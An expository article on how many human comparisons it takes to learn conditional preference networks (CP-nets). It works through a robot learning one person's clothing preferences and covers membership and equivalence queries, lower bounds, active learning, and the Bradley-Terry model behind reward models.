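# How many human comparisons it takes to learn conditional preferences

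## What are conditional preferences, and what does it mean to learn them from comparisons?

A preference is conditional when the value a person prefers for one feature of an option depends on the option's other features or on the situation in which the person chooses. Someone may want red wine with one dish and white with another, or a short answer to one question and a long answer to the next. Software that acts for a person has to learn such preferences, commonly by showing the person two options and asking which one they prefer. Researchers have long studied this problem for recommender systems and product configuration, and developers of large language models now collect such comparisons in bulk. Each comparison takes a person's time and attention, so it matters how many a learner needs and how much well-chosen questions can reduce that number.

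An *attribute* is a feature that can take two or more values, and an *outcome* is one complete option, with a value for every attribute. A *comparison* is a person's answer when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. We write $n$ for the number of attributes. If each has two values, there are $2^n$ outcomes, which is 64 for six attributes and more than a million for twenty. Nobody can rank a million outcomes by hand, so the learner has to rely on some structure that lets it infer many preferences from one answer.

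The preferences discussed here hold "other things equal". *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) borrows an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife, while they were discussing what table to buy, that a round one was better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table is better than every square one. Such a statement covers many pairs of outcomes, but only pairs that match in everything else.

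### The evening-dress example

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) adapts an example from Boutilier and colleagues in which a domestic robot picks Susan's outfits for evening ceremonies and must learn what she likes. Her wardrobe has six attributes (coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes), each with two values. Only the jacket, trousers and shirt matter to her, but the robot doesn't know this at the start. She prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones, whatever else she wears. She prefers a red shirt to a white one if her jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white shirt if they differ.

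A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, represents this with a directed graph and a set of tables. The graph has an arrow from one attribute to another wherever the preference over the second depends on the value of the first. The first attribute is then a *parent* of the second. Each attribute has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row gives the attribute's preferred value, other things equal. Susan's graph has two arrows, from jacket to shirt and from trousers to shirt, and her tables have six rows in total.

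| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | none | black over white |
| Trousers | none | black over white |
| Shirt | black jacket, black trousers | red over white |
| Shirt | white jacket, white trousers | red over white |
| Shirt | black jacket, white trousers | white over red |
| Shirt | white jacket, black trousers | white over red |

Below, $k$ is the most parents that any attribute may have, and $e$ is the number of arrows. Both equal 2 in this example. When attributes have two values, each extra parent doubles the rows in an attribute's table, so an attribute with $k$ parents needs $2^k$ rows. This growth is why conditional preferences can take many comparisons to learn.

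Susan's CP-net is *acyclic*, meaning that following its arrows never leads back to an attribute already visited. Cycles can produce contradictions. A person who wants the hat to match the coat, and the coat to contrast with the hat, could keep changing one and then the other forever, and every change would count as an improvement. Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one complete ranking of the outcomes fits any acyclic CP-net, so these endless improvements cannot happen without a cycle.

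### From single changes to a ranking

A *swap* is a pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute. One row of a table determines which outcome in a swap is preferred. Comparing outcomes that differ in more than one attribute requires a chain of swaps.

Suppose Susan is wearing black trousers and choosing between a white jacket with a red shirt and a black jacket with a white shirt. No single row covers this pair. But starting from the white jacket and red shirt, she gains by changing to a white shirt, because the jacket and trousers differ, and gains again by changing to a black jacket. The black jacket with the white shirt is therefore better, even though it breaks her rule that an all-black suit goes with a red shirt. Boutilier and colleagues note, as a general and slightly surprising property of CP-nets, that breaking a parent's preference is worse than breaking the preference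 of an attribute that depends on it. Nobody has to ask Susan about that priority, because it follows from reading her rows as "other things equal".

Without the coat, hat and shoes, there are eight outfits, which form 28 pairs. Chains of improvements order 24 of them, with the black suit and red shirt at the top and the all-white outfit at the bottom. The other four pairs each compare a black jacket and white trousers with a white jacket and black trousers. Susan's rows don't specify whether the jacket or the trousers matter more, so no chain connects the outfits in these pairs. She may well have a preference, but expressing that trade-off would take another kind of model, such as a numerical utility.

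The number of unordered pairs depends on the graph. With three attributes and no arrows, nine of the 28 pairs are unordered. In an example from Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues' *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, the second attribute depends on the first and the third on the second, and only one pair is unordered. Dependencies make the tables longer, but they can also order more of the pairs.

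### Three goals

The number of answers a learner needs depends on its goal. The most demanding goal is *exact identification*, which means finding the one model that agrees with the person on every comparison the model covers. For Susan, the robot would have to learn all six rows. If it already knew the two arrows, six questions would be enough, one per row. But it does not know them, and most of the difficulty of learning CP-nets comes from having to find the arrows.

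*Approximate learning*, which computer scientists call PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, tolerates some error. Comparisons are drawn at random from some distribution, and the learner must, with high probability, produce a model that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of comparisons from that same distribution. The error rate depends on the distribution, so it means little on its own. If a robot has everything right except that it believes Susan always prefers a red shirt, it is wrong about two of the twelve swaps among the eight outfits, an error of about 17 percent if all swaps are equally likely. If Susan hardly ever mixes black and white, those two swaps hardly ever come up, and the same model can meet a much smaller ε.

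Often the learner only has to *find one good option*. For a known CP-net, Boutilier and colleagues do this by going through the graph from parents to children and setting each attribute to its preferred value, given the values already set. A robot that knew the arrows could ask its questions in the same order. It would ask whether the person prefers a black or white jacket, then black or white trousers. If the person chose black for both, it would ask whether they prefer a red or white shirt with them. These three answers are enough to find the best outfit without learning which shirt the person prefers with a white jacket.

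Asking fewer questions can leave out preferences that matter later. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that a full model of a person's preferences is useful when their favourite items are unavailable and is easier to adapt when their preferences change. For example, if Susan's black trousers are in the wash, the three answers no longer determine which shirt she prefers.

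### Kinds of question, and answers with noise

Learning theory distinguishes two kinds of query that a learner can put to a person. In a *membership query*, the learner selects a comparison and the person answers it. The name comes from treating a preference as a set of ordered pairs and asking whether a given pair is a member. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a whole preference model, and the person either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a pair the model gets wrong.

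People cannot check a whole model for correctness, so Koriche and Zanuttini suggest letting the robot act on its current model until it makes a mistake. Suppose its model contains only Susan's preference for a black jacket. One evening the white trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, and Susan exchanges the shirt for a red one. From this counterexample, the robot adds the rule that she prefers red shirts to white ones. Before the next ceremony the black trousers are dirty, so the robot lays out the black jacket, the white trousers and, following its new rule, the red shirt. Susan exchanges the red shirt for a white one, which shows that the rule was too general. The next morning the robot asks her a few membership queries to find out what made the difference, and in this example two are enough to identify the trousers.

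If Susan answers "no" when asked whether she prefers A to B, she may prefer B, or she may have no settled preference. In another of Koriche and Zanuttini's examples, she books flights, and on day flights she sometimes likes a stopover and sometimes does not, so her table has no row for day flights. When every table is complete, a "no" on a swap always means that she prefers the other option.

Both kinds of query, in their basic form, assume that people answer correctly and consistently. The usual way to drop that assumption is the *logistic choice model*, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome a numerical utility $u$ and sets

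$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

If two outcomes have equal utility, the person is equally likely to choose either. If their utilities differ by 1, the better outcome has a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 percent chance. Only the difference matters, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Unlike a CP-net, the model ranks every pair of outcomes except ties, including the four pairs that Susan's CP-net leaves unranked.

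This formula is the default training objective for *reward models*, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons to score a language model's responses. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each response has a single fixed utility, each annotator judges it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's older model. These assumptions treat disagreement between people as random variation around one shared utility, which is a strong assumption when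 people have different tastes.

### The least number of answers

A learner that must be able to reach any of $M$ different models needs at least $\log_2 M$ yes-or-no answers in the worst case, whatever questions it asks. This is because $q$ answers can form at most $2^q$ different sequences, and the learner needs a different sequence for each model, so $2^q \geq M$.

For CP-nets, $M$ is found by counting. Allen, Goldsmith and Mattei, in *Counting, Ranking, and Randomly Generating CP-nets*, multiply the numbers of possible tables at each attribute of a graph, then add the products over all acyclic graphs. Two attributes without an arrow allow 2 × 2 = 4 CP-nets. With an arrow, the parent still has two possible tables, and the child also has two because its preference must change with the parent's value. Each direction of the arrow therefore adds four CP-nets, for a total of twelve. For larger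 numbers of attributes, Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) give the totals below in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Two-valued attributes | Outcomes | Acyclic CP-nets with complete tables | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 488 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 481,776 | 19 |
| 5 | 32 | 157,549,032,992 | 38 |
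| 6 | 64 | about 4.06 × 10²¹ | 72 |

The bound also explains why some goals take more comparisons than others, since $M$ is the number of possible end results. Susan's graph, with its two arrows known, allows 40 CP-nets, so identifying hers takes at least six answers, and asking one question per row takes exactly six. Her best outfit is one of eight, so finding it takes at least three answers, which is how many the sweep from parents to children used.

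This count gives only a lower bound. With three attributes and an unknown graph, the bound is nine comparisons, but Alanazi and colleagues show that a learner restricted to swaps needs all twelve in the worst case. The bound does not apply in this form to equivalence queries, because a counterexample is one of many possible replies and can carry more than one bit. A noisy answer to a comparison carries less than one bit.

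### Conditions that people choose and conditions that are given

Susan's taste in shirts depends on the colour of her jacket, a condition she also chooses. The best response from an assistant likewise depends on the user's request, but the assistant doesn't choose that condition, and nobody needs to know whether one request is better than another.

A reward model gives a score $r(x, y)$ to response $y$ under prompt $x$, and annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves these preference probabilities unchanged, because the amount cancels in the difference between the two scores. Such comparisons therefore contain no information about whether a good answer to one request ranks above a good answer to another. In the jacket example, by contrast, the comparison between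 a black jacket and a white one fills the jacket's row.

An attribute can be a choice in one situation and a given condition in another. While the black trousers are in the wash, trouser colour is a given for the evening, so the sweep starts from white and fills in the rest. If a dress code always dictated the jacket, its row would drop out of Susan's CP-net and eight of the twelve swaps would remain. All four shirt rows would stay, because the robot would have to be ready for either jacket colour. When a condition is given, the learner doesn't need comparisons between conditions, but it still has to learn everything the person wants under each one.

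For Susan that means a handful of rows. An assistant may face any request that a person can type, and no one can fill in a row for each, so learning the preferences depends on how far an answer under one request carries over to others. Sun and colleagues describe each prompt together with its response as a list of numbers, and learn the score as a function of that list. Their set-up does not require the two responses in a comparison to share a prompt, and they find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of making them share one. An annotator who compares answers to two different prompts is in effect treating the request as part of the option, like the jacket.

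## How many comparisons identify a CP-net if every answer is correct?

Susan's robot has to find the arrows in her CP-net as well as fill in the six rows. The number of comparisons needed to find the arrows depends mainly on how many parents an attribute may have. The results below assume that every attribute has two values, that the person answers every question correctly, and, unless stated otherwise, that the tables are complete.

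The learner asks only about swaps, because the answers to all swaps determine a CP-net completely. Alanazi and colleagues also expect swaps to be easier for people. A laptop shopper can usually choose between two machines that differ in a single feature, but may struggle when each machine has something nice that the other lacks. Alanazi and colleagues leave open whether a learner that could ask about any pair would need fewer comparisons.

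### How large a CP-net can be

In an acyclic CP-net, one can always list the attributes so that parents come before children. The first attribute on the list then has no parents, the next has at most one, the one after that at most two, and so on until the limit $k$ takes over. The largest CP-net gives every attribute as many parents as its place on the list allows. Its first $k$ attributes have 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{k-1}$ rows, which add up to $2^k - 1$. Each of the other $n-k$ attributes has $2^k$ rows. The largest possible number of rows is therefore

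$$(n-k)\,2^k + 2^k - 1.$$

The same CP-net also has the most arrows, $k(n-k) + k(k-1)/2$.

A CP-net over 20 attributes has up to 39 rows and 19 arrows if each attribute has at most one parent, and up to 143 rows and 54 arrows if each has at most three. With no limit ($k = 19$), it can have 1,048,575 rows. In all three cases there are 10,485,760 swaps, because each of the 20 attributes can change against $2^{19}$ settings of the others. A CP-net with at most three parents per attribute therefore represents more than ten million preferences in at most 143 rows, and the hope is that a learner needs a number of questions closer to 143 than to ten million.

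### A lower bound from the rows

The *VC dimension* of a class of models is the largest number of comparisons for which every combination of answers is produced by some model in the class. For CP-nets it is at least the number of rows in the largest table set. If we pick one swap for each row of the largest CP-net, any pattern of answers to these swaps is one way of filling in the rows, so every pattern is possible.

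Alanazi and colleagues prove that, with no limit on parents, the VC dimension is exactly this number, $2^n - 1$. They show that it cannot be higher by treating each of the $2^n$ outcomes as a point and each swap as a line between two points. Any $2^n$ lines among these points must include a closed loop. One pattern of answers would then make each outcome on the loop better than the one before it, all the way round, which no consistent set of preferences allows.

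A learner that uses only membership queries needs at least $d$ answers, where $d$ is the VC dimension, because yes-or-no answers must distinguish at least $2^d$ models. Adding equivalence queries may reduce the number needed, since a counterexample can give more information than a yes or a no. Koriche and Zanuttini apply a general theorem of Auer and Long to show that a learner with both kinds of query still needs at least $\log_2(4/3)d$ queries, or about $0.415d$. For 20 attributes, this means at least 17 queries with one parent each, at least 60 with up to three, and about 435,000 with no limit on parents.

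### At most one parent per attribute

For this case, Alanazi and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no equivalence queries and works through the attributes one at a time. In a simplified version of Susan's example, her choice of shirt depends only on her jacket. She prefers a red shirt with a black jacket and a white shirt with a white one. The robot knows only that the shirt has at most one parent.

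1. The robot sets every other attribute to its first value and asks about the shirt. With a trench coat, a large hat, a black jacket, black trousers and heels, Susan prefers red.
2. It sets every other attribute to its second value and asks again. With a parka, a small hat, a white jacket, white trousers and flat shoes, she prefers white. Had she said red again, the robot could have stopped here, because any single parent has now taken both of its values.
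3. Since the answers differ, one of the five other attributes is the parent. The robot goes back to the first outfit and changes only the coat and hat. Susan still prefers red, which clears both of them.
4. It goes back to the first outfit once more and changes only the jacket. Susan now prefers white, so the jacket is the parent.

The robot can fill in the table without asking more questions, because it already learned the preference for each jacket colour from the two test questions. Each search question roughly halves the number of possible parents, so finding a parent takes about $\log_2 n$ questions. Two tests for each attribute and one search for each arrow come to at most $2n + e\log_2 n$ membership queries.

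With 20 attributes and 19 arrows, the tests take 40 questions. Each search among 19 suspects takes at most five, so the 19 searches take at most 95 and the total is at most 135. (The formula gives about 122 because it doesn't round each search up to a whole number of questions.) At five seconds a question, Susan would finish in a little over 11 minutes. Going through all 10,485,760 swaps at the same pace would take her about 20 months without a break.

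No method can do much better in the worst case. The counting bound from the previous section applies here too. There are $(n+1)^{n-1}$ ways to draw the arrows among $n$ attributes when each has at most one parent and there are no cycles. Each attribute has two possible tables, whether or not it has a parent. For 20 attributes that makes $2^{20} \times 21^{19}$ CP-nets, so a learner needs at least 104 yes-or-no answers in the worst case, whichever comparisons it picks. The algorithm needs 135, about 30% more than this bound.

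### Why it is costly to show that nothing matters

The two test questions don't reveal Susan's actual preferences. In the first test outfit the jacket and trousers are both black, and in the second they are both white. Because the colours match in each outfit, she prefers a red shirt both times, and the robot would wrongly conclude that she always prefers red. When a preference may have two parents, a change in one can cancel a change in the other, so the learner also has to try mixed cases, such as a black jacket with white trousers.

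Learning is hard in general because a single row can differ from all the others. Suppose someone prefers the large hat except when wearing a parka, white trousers and flat shoes. A robot that has never asked about hats with exactly that combination cannot tell this person apart from someone who always prefers the large hat.

Bshouty and Costa (2017) give a proof along these lines in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its many variables, and learning one attribute's table is the same problem. Suppose that all the answers so far have been the same, and that for some $k$ attributes one combination of values has never come up. The answer might always be the same, or it might differ only under that combination. A learner that has to be certain must therefore keep asking until every group of $k$ attributes has appeared in all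 $2^k$ of its combinations. A collection of settings with this property is called a *universal set*.

A universal set can be much smaller than the set of all possible settings, because one setting covers a combination for every group at once. When the robot asks about Susan's shirt, the other five attributes have 32 settings. If it knows that there are at most two parents, six of them are enough:

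| Coat | Hat | Jacket | Trousers | Shoes | Shirt Susan prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trench | large | black | black | heels | red |
| parka | small | white | black | heels | white |
| trench | small | white | white | heels | red |
| trench | large | white | white | flats | red |
| parka | large | black | white | flats | white |
| parka | small | black | black | flats | red |

Any two of the first five columns contain all four combinations of their values. The algorithm of Alanazi and colleagues for $k$ parents asks these questions first and then looks for disagreements. Susan gives different answers for the top two outfits, which differ in coat, hat and jacket. The robot then asks about the top outfit with only the coat and hat changed. Susan still says red, so the jacket must be a parent.

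The robot then sorts the six answers by jacket colour. With a black jacket Susan said red, white and red, so the shirt must have another parent. The top outfit and the fifth one both have a black jacket but differ in coat, trousers and shoes. The robot changes only the trousers in the top outfit and Susan says white, so the trousers are the other parent. That makes eight questions for the shirt. All four combinations of jacket and trousers already appear in the table, so the robot can read off the four rows.

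The jacket, which has no parents, takes six questions. One answer would fill in its only row. The other five are needed just to establish that her preference for black does not change with the rest of the outfit.

The need for this many comparisons isn't specific to the algorithm. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the number of answered comparisons that a teacher who already knows the model, such as Susan's CP-net, needs in the worst case to single it out from the rest of the class. No learner can use fewer membership queries in the worst case, because the answers it has received when it stops must rule out every other model, and a teacher could have presented the same comparisons and answers.

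Alanazi and colleagues work out some cases with three attributes and no limit on parents, where there are 12 swaps in all. The largest kind of CP-net, with seven rows, takes seven examples to teach. A CP-net with a single arrow takes ten. One with no arrows has only three rows but takes all 12.

This is because arrows rule out other arrows. In the seven-row CP-net, four examples show that the last attribute depends on both of the others. Neither of those can then depend on it, since that would make a cycle, and three more examples settle the rest. With no arrows, nothing is ruled out and each swap might be the one exception, so the preferences that are simplest to write down take the most examples to verify.

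### What several parents cost

In general, the algorithm needs one universal set of questions for each attribute and one search for each of the $e$ arrows. If $U_k$ is the size of the smallest universal set for the other $n-1$ attributes, the total is about $nU_k + e\log_2 n$ questions. The teaching dimension is at least $nU_k$, so no learner that relies on membership queries can avoid the first term.

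Nobody has an exact formula for $U_k$ for general $k$, but for $k \geq 2$ it lies between $2^k\log n$ and $k2^k\log n$, up to constant factors. $U_k$ grows slowly with the number of attributes. For two parents, six settings are enough for up to 11 attributes and eight for up to 36. It grows fast with the number of parents, because $k$ parents have $2^k$ combinations of values and each combination needs its own setting.

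For three parents and 20 attributes, random settings give a usable figure. The 19 other attributes form 969 groups of three, each with eight combinations, which makes 7,752 combinations to cover. A random setting misses any one of them with probability 7/8. The chance that $m$ random settings miss at least one is therefore at most

$$7752 \times (7/8)^m,$$

which drops below 1 at $m = 68$. So a universal set of 68 settings must exist, and a computer can keep drawing sets until it finds one, before anybody answers a question. The same set works for every attribute. That makes 20 × 68 = 1,360 questions, plus at most 5 for each of up to 54 arrows, or 1,630 in total.

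A learner can ask fewer questions if it accepts a small chance of error, because its settings then have to work only for the person's actual group of parents, while a universal set has to work for every group that might be the parents. If an attribute has three parents, 51 random settings have a more than 99 percent chance of covering all eight rows of its table, however many other attributes there are. To be equally sure of having a full universal set, the learner would need 102 random settings with 20 attributes and 192 with a thousand. For a single table, Bshouty and Costa show that a randomised learner that chooses its questions as it goes needs on the order of $k\log n + 2^k\log(1/\delta)$ of them, where $\delta$ is its chance of failure and is at most $1/k$. A learner that must be certain needs at least on the order of $2^k\log n$.

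If the number of parents is unlimited, a learner that must be certain loses these savings. Any preference might depend on all 19 other attributes, in which case each of its rows covers a single swap. A universal set for all 19 contains all $2^{19}$ of their settings. In the worst case, the learner has to ask about all 10,485,760 swaps, ten times the number of rows in the largest CP-net. A person whose preferences don't depend on any other attribute is one such case.

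So a learner that relies on membership queries needs to know an upper limit on the number of parents in advance. If it assumes one parent and there are two, it can finish with a wrong model and no sign of the error, as the robot did with the shirts.

### Adding equivalence queries

Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm doesn't need to know the limit. It is the one behind the earlier story in which Susan exchanges a shirt and the robot asks two questions the next morning. The robot begins with an empty model and proposes it. Whenever it adds a row, it also stores the outfit from which it learned that row. Each counterexample is a swap, and the robot handles it in one of these ways:

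- If the model has no row for the swap, the robot adds one. The condition of the new row consists of the values, in that outfit, of the parents it has found so far.
- If the model has a row that gives the wrong answer, the row is too general. The outfit stored with it and the outfit in the counterexample agree on all the known parents, yet Susan's preference differs between them. They must therefore differ in a parent that the robot has not found. The robot finds it by binary search between the two outfits, adds it to every row for that attribute, and reads the missing values off the stored outfits. If Susan has the opposite preference in the counterexample, it adds a row for that too.

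Koriche and Zanuttini prove that every row and arrow the model acquires has a counterpart in the person's true CP-net. A row may be too general at first, but it becomes a true row once the robot has found the missing parents. Every counterexample adds at least one row or one arrow, so there can be at most $|N|$ counterexamples, where $|N|$ is the number of rows plus the number of arrows in the true CP-net. One more equivalence query confirms the final model, so the robot needs at most $|N| + 1$ equivalence queries. The searches take at most $e\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ membership queries, since the robot finds each arrow once.

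Susan's CP-net has six rows and two arrows, so $|N|$ is 8. The robot needs at most nine equivalence queries and six membership queries to learn her preferences. It also learns that she doesn't care about coats, hats or shoes, because the algorithm allows tables with missing rows.

If her wardrobe had 1,000 attributes and still only the jacket, trousers and shirt mattered, the limit on equivalence queries would stay at nine, and the limit on membership queries would rise from six to 20. The 997 irrelevant attributes never produce a counterexample. They only add candidates to the two searches, and doubling the number of candidates adds one membership query to each search. Learning theorists call an algorithm *attribute-efficient* when its number of queries grows with the size of the true model but only logarithmically with the number of attributes.

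Alanazi and colleagues point out that no algorithm can achieve this with membership queries alone. Someone with no preferences has a CP-net of size zero, but the learner still has to ask about every attribute to discover that. If rows can be missing, it also has to ask about each swap in both directions, because a "no" may mean indifference. In the 1,000-attribute wardrobe, where each attribute has at most two parents, each irrelevant attribute takes at least eight questions, which adds up to nearly 8,000.

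The table compares the two approaches for 20 attributes with complete tables. The figures are upper limits, calculated from the guarantees above.

| Most parents per attribute | Rows | Arrows | Queries, membership only | Queries, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 39 | 19 | 135 | 154 |
| 2 | 75 | 37 | 345 | 298 |
| 3 | 143 | 54 | 1,630 | 468 |
| 19 (no limit) | 1,048,575 | 190 | 10,485,760 | 1,049,716 |

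In this comparison, equivalence queries save nothing when each variable has at most one parent, but they cut the total number of questions by more than two thirds when it can have up to three. They replace the questions needed to show that a preference doesn't depend on any more variables, because a person who confirms a model settles all of those at once.

### A correction, and how close the algorithm is to the best possible

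Koriche and Zanuttini also estimated how close their algorithm is to optimal. They derived a lower bound on the VC dimension, multiplied it by $\log_2(4/3)$, and concluded that the algorithm was optimal up to a small term. Alanazi and colleagues later found that this bound is wrong when attributes can have many parents.

The old bound mistakenly assumes that $e$ arrows can always give $e/k$ attributes $k$ parents each. With 20 attributes and no limit on parents, there can be 190 arrows, so the bound counts 190/19 = 10 attributes with 19 parents each. But an attribute with 19 parents depends on every other attribute, so two such attributes would depend on each other. Only the last attribute on the list can have 19 parents, the one before it can have at most 18, and so on. As a result, the old bound gives 5,242,490 when the VC dimension is 1,048,575.

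The correction changes only how the algorithm compares with the optimum, not the algorithm or its query limits. With no limit on parents, the algorithm needs at most about 1.05 million queries and the corrected lower bound is about 435,000, so the algorithm is within a factor of 2.5 of the best possible. With three parents, it needs at most 468 queries and the lower bound is 60, which leaves much more room for a better algorithm or a better bound.

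When attributes have few parents, the original construction still holds, and it can give a stronger lower bound on the VC dimension than counting rows. For 20 attributes with one parent each, the construction gives a bound of 48, while counting rows gives 39. The construction's bound is higher because the answers must also identify which attribute is the parent.

These figures all count every row separately, even when a short statement would cover many of them. A person might want a red shirt whenever the jacket is black or the shoes are flat, with eight other parents mattering only in the remaining cases. That table has 1,024 rows, and one short rule covers 768 of them. One could instead look for an algorithm whose workload depends on the length of the shortest description. Koriche and Zanuttini show that, for possibly incomplete tables, finding one is at least as hard as learning a general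 logical formula written as a list of alternatives (a DNF formula) from the same kinds of query, which was a long-standing open problem when they wrote.

### What an equivalence query costs a person

The totals in the table count membership and equivalence queries together, although equivalence queries can be harder to answer. Taken literally, an equivalence query can mean checking 143 rows for a mistake. Alanazi and colleagues consider this unreasonable to ask of online shoppers, which is partly why they developed their algorithms for membership queries.

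When the robot learns from Susan's corrections instead, she has to put up with its mistakes rather than spend time reading. It could make as many as 197 mistakes on a CP-net with 143 rows and 54 arrows, and Susan attends ceremonies only occasionally. Alanazi and colleagues also object that a shop's software is meant to find the best product for a customer, which is different from predicting the customer's choice between two arbitrary products. Much of the model may never be tested, so a long run without corrections is weaker evidence than the confirmation the theory assumes.

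Koriche and Zanuttini prove that the robot also cannot identify acyclic CP-nets efficiently from corrections (equivalence queries) alone, so it still has to ask some questions of its own choosing.

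## Why does it matter which comparisons are asked?

Suppose Susan prefers a direct flight to one with a stopover, as long as it doesn't cost too much more. The condition is now a number, the extra price, which runs from $0 to $1,000. Her robot has to find the price at which she switches. It first asks about an extra $500. If she would still fly direct, it asks about $750 next, and if not, $250. Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers the range is less than $8 wide, under 1 percent of its original width.

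Now suppose the robot sees her choices only at random extra prices. Most of these prices are far from her limit, so her choices there add nothing. If the robot estimates her limit as the lowest extra price she refused, it is wrong on more than 1 percent of prices only when no comparison fell within the $10 just above the true limit. With $m$ random comparisons, the chance of that is $0.99^m$, which drops below 5 percent at $m = 299$.

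| Error allowed | Chosen comparisons | Random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 29 |
| 1% | 7 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, use a threshold like this as the classic example of why choosing questions helps. To reach an error of ε, a learner needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen answers or $1/\varepsilon$ random ones. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), gains this large typically appear only for fairly simple model classes and when errors in the answers follow a favourable pattern.

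### When choosing gains little

Susan might also like a stopover that is long enough for a meal but not so long that she gets bored. Suppose there are 100 possible lengths and she likes at most one of them. A "no" to one length rules out only that length, so the robot may have to ask about all 100. Wang and Dughmi show that for intervals like this, reaching an error of $1/n$ takes on the order of $n$ questions, even if the learner can ask about any point. The hat preference that changed only with a parka, white trousers and flat shoes was hard to find for the same reason.

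If Susan likes a quarter of all lengths, the robot soon finds one she likes, and two binary searches then find the ends of the range. So the gain from choosing the questions depends on how rare the less common answer is. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) gives a bound that also depends on this, for preferences that weigh $d$ attributes against a cut-off, when the attributes are normally distributed and some answers may be wrong. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs $\min(1/p, 1/\varepsilon) + d$ questions, where $p$ is the share of the rarer answer. The first term is roughly the number of questions needed to find one example of that answer.

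It also matters whether the robot may invent its questions. Suppose Susan weighs the extra price of a direct flight against the hours it saves, so that a straight line separates the flights she would take from those she would refuse. If the robot can only ask about flights on sale, and these lie along an outward-bulging curve, a line can separate any single flight from the rest, so the robot may have to ask about each one. If it can make up flights, it can locate the line by binary search, and the number of questions is again logarithmic. Wang and Dughmi acknowledge that made-up questions can be unnatural or hard for people to interpret.

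In 2015, Hanneke and Yang found the exact condition for a logarithmic rate when a learner picks comparisons from a given pool and gets correct answers. It depends on a quantity they call the *star number*. Take one model and a set of comparisons such that, for each comparison in the set, some other model disagrees with the first on that comparison and no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. If it is finite, about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ answers are enough; otherwise, the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. CP-nets over 20 attributes have a finite star number, but with no limit on parents it equals the number of swaps, 10,485,760, because any swap could be the one exception to a CP-net without arrows. No one has yet proved an exact condition for learners that can make up their own questions.

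In these hard cases, some of the questions are needed only to verify that the model is right. If Susan dislikes all stopovers, a robot that starts by assuming so is right before it asks anything, and its 100 questions only confirm it. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a result by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan for learners that don't have to verify their own accuracy. For any class with a finite VC dimension and any fixed distribution of comparisons, every method that learns from randomly drawn comparisons has a counterpart that chooses its questions and eventually needs fewer of them, whatever the (non-trivial) preference. The saving can be much smaller than in the threshold example, and the learner may be unable to detect when its model is good enough.

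### Why corrections alone are not enough

A robot that learns only from Susan's corrections has little control over which comparisons it sees, so it cannot identify CP-nets efficiently, even when every correction concerns a swap. In Koriche and Zanuttini's proof, one attribute has $\log_2 n$ hidden parents.

For example, a wardrobe might have 1,024 attributes. One is the hat, which can be large or small, and each of the others is plain or fancy. Susan prefers the large hat if ten particular items are all fancy, and the small hat otherwise. The robot has to find out which ten, and there are about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities.

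The robot proposes a CP-net with at most $n^2$ rows, which is about a million. The counterexample it gets back depends on what the model predicts about hats:

- If the model never predicts the large hat, the counterexample is an outfit in which everything is fancy. Susan wants the large hat with it, but she would want that whichever ten items mattered, so the robot rules out nothing.
- If the model predicts the large hat under some condition, that condition involves at most 20 items, because a table with 21 parents would have more than two million rows. The counterexample is an outfit that meets the condition and has exactly 20 fancy items. Susan wants the small hat with it. The robot learns only that her ten items are not all among these 20, which rules out 184,756 possibilities.

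At that rate the robot could need about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ corrections. If it can also ask its own questions, Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm needs at most 1,045 corrections and 100 membership queries. As $n$ grows, the share of possibilities that a counterexample rules out shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$, so no polynomial number of corrections alone is enough.

This is a worst case, in which every counterexample is as uninformative as possible. Susan's real corrections might reveal more. The robot is also required to learn her preferences exactly. If each item is equally likely to be plain or fancy, all ten are fancy in only one outfit in 1,024, so a robot that always hands her the small hat is wrong about hats less than 0.1 percent of the time.

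The limit on the size of the model matters too. A robot with unlimited memory could keep a list of all $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities and always predict what most of them imply. Each mistake would rule out at least half of the remaining possibilities, so 78 corrections would be enough. Corrections can therefore carry enough information to identify Susan's preferences, but a robot limited to models of manageable size can't extract it.

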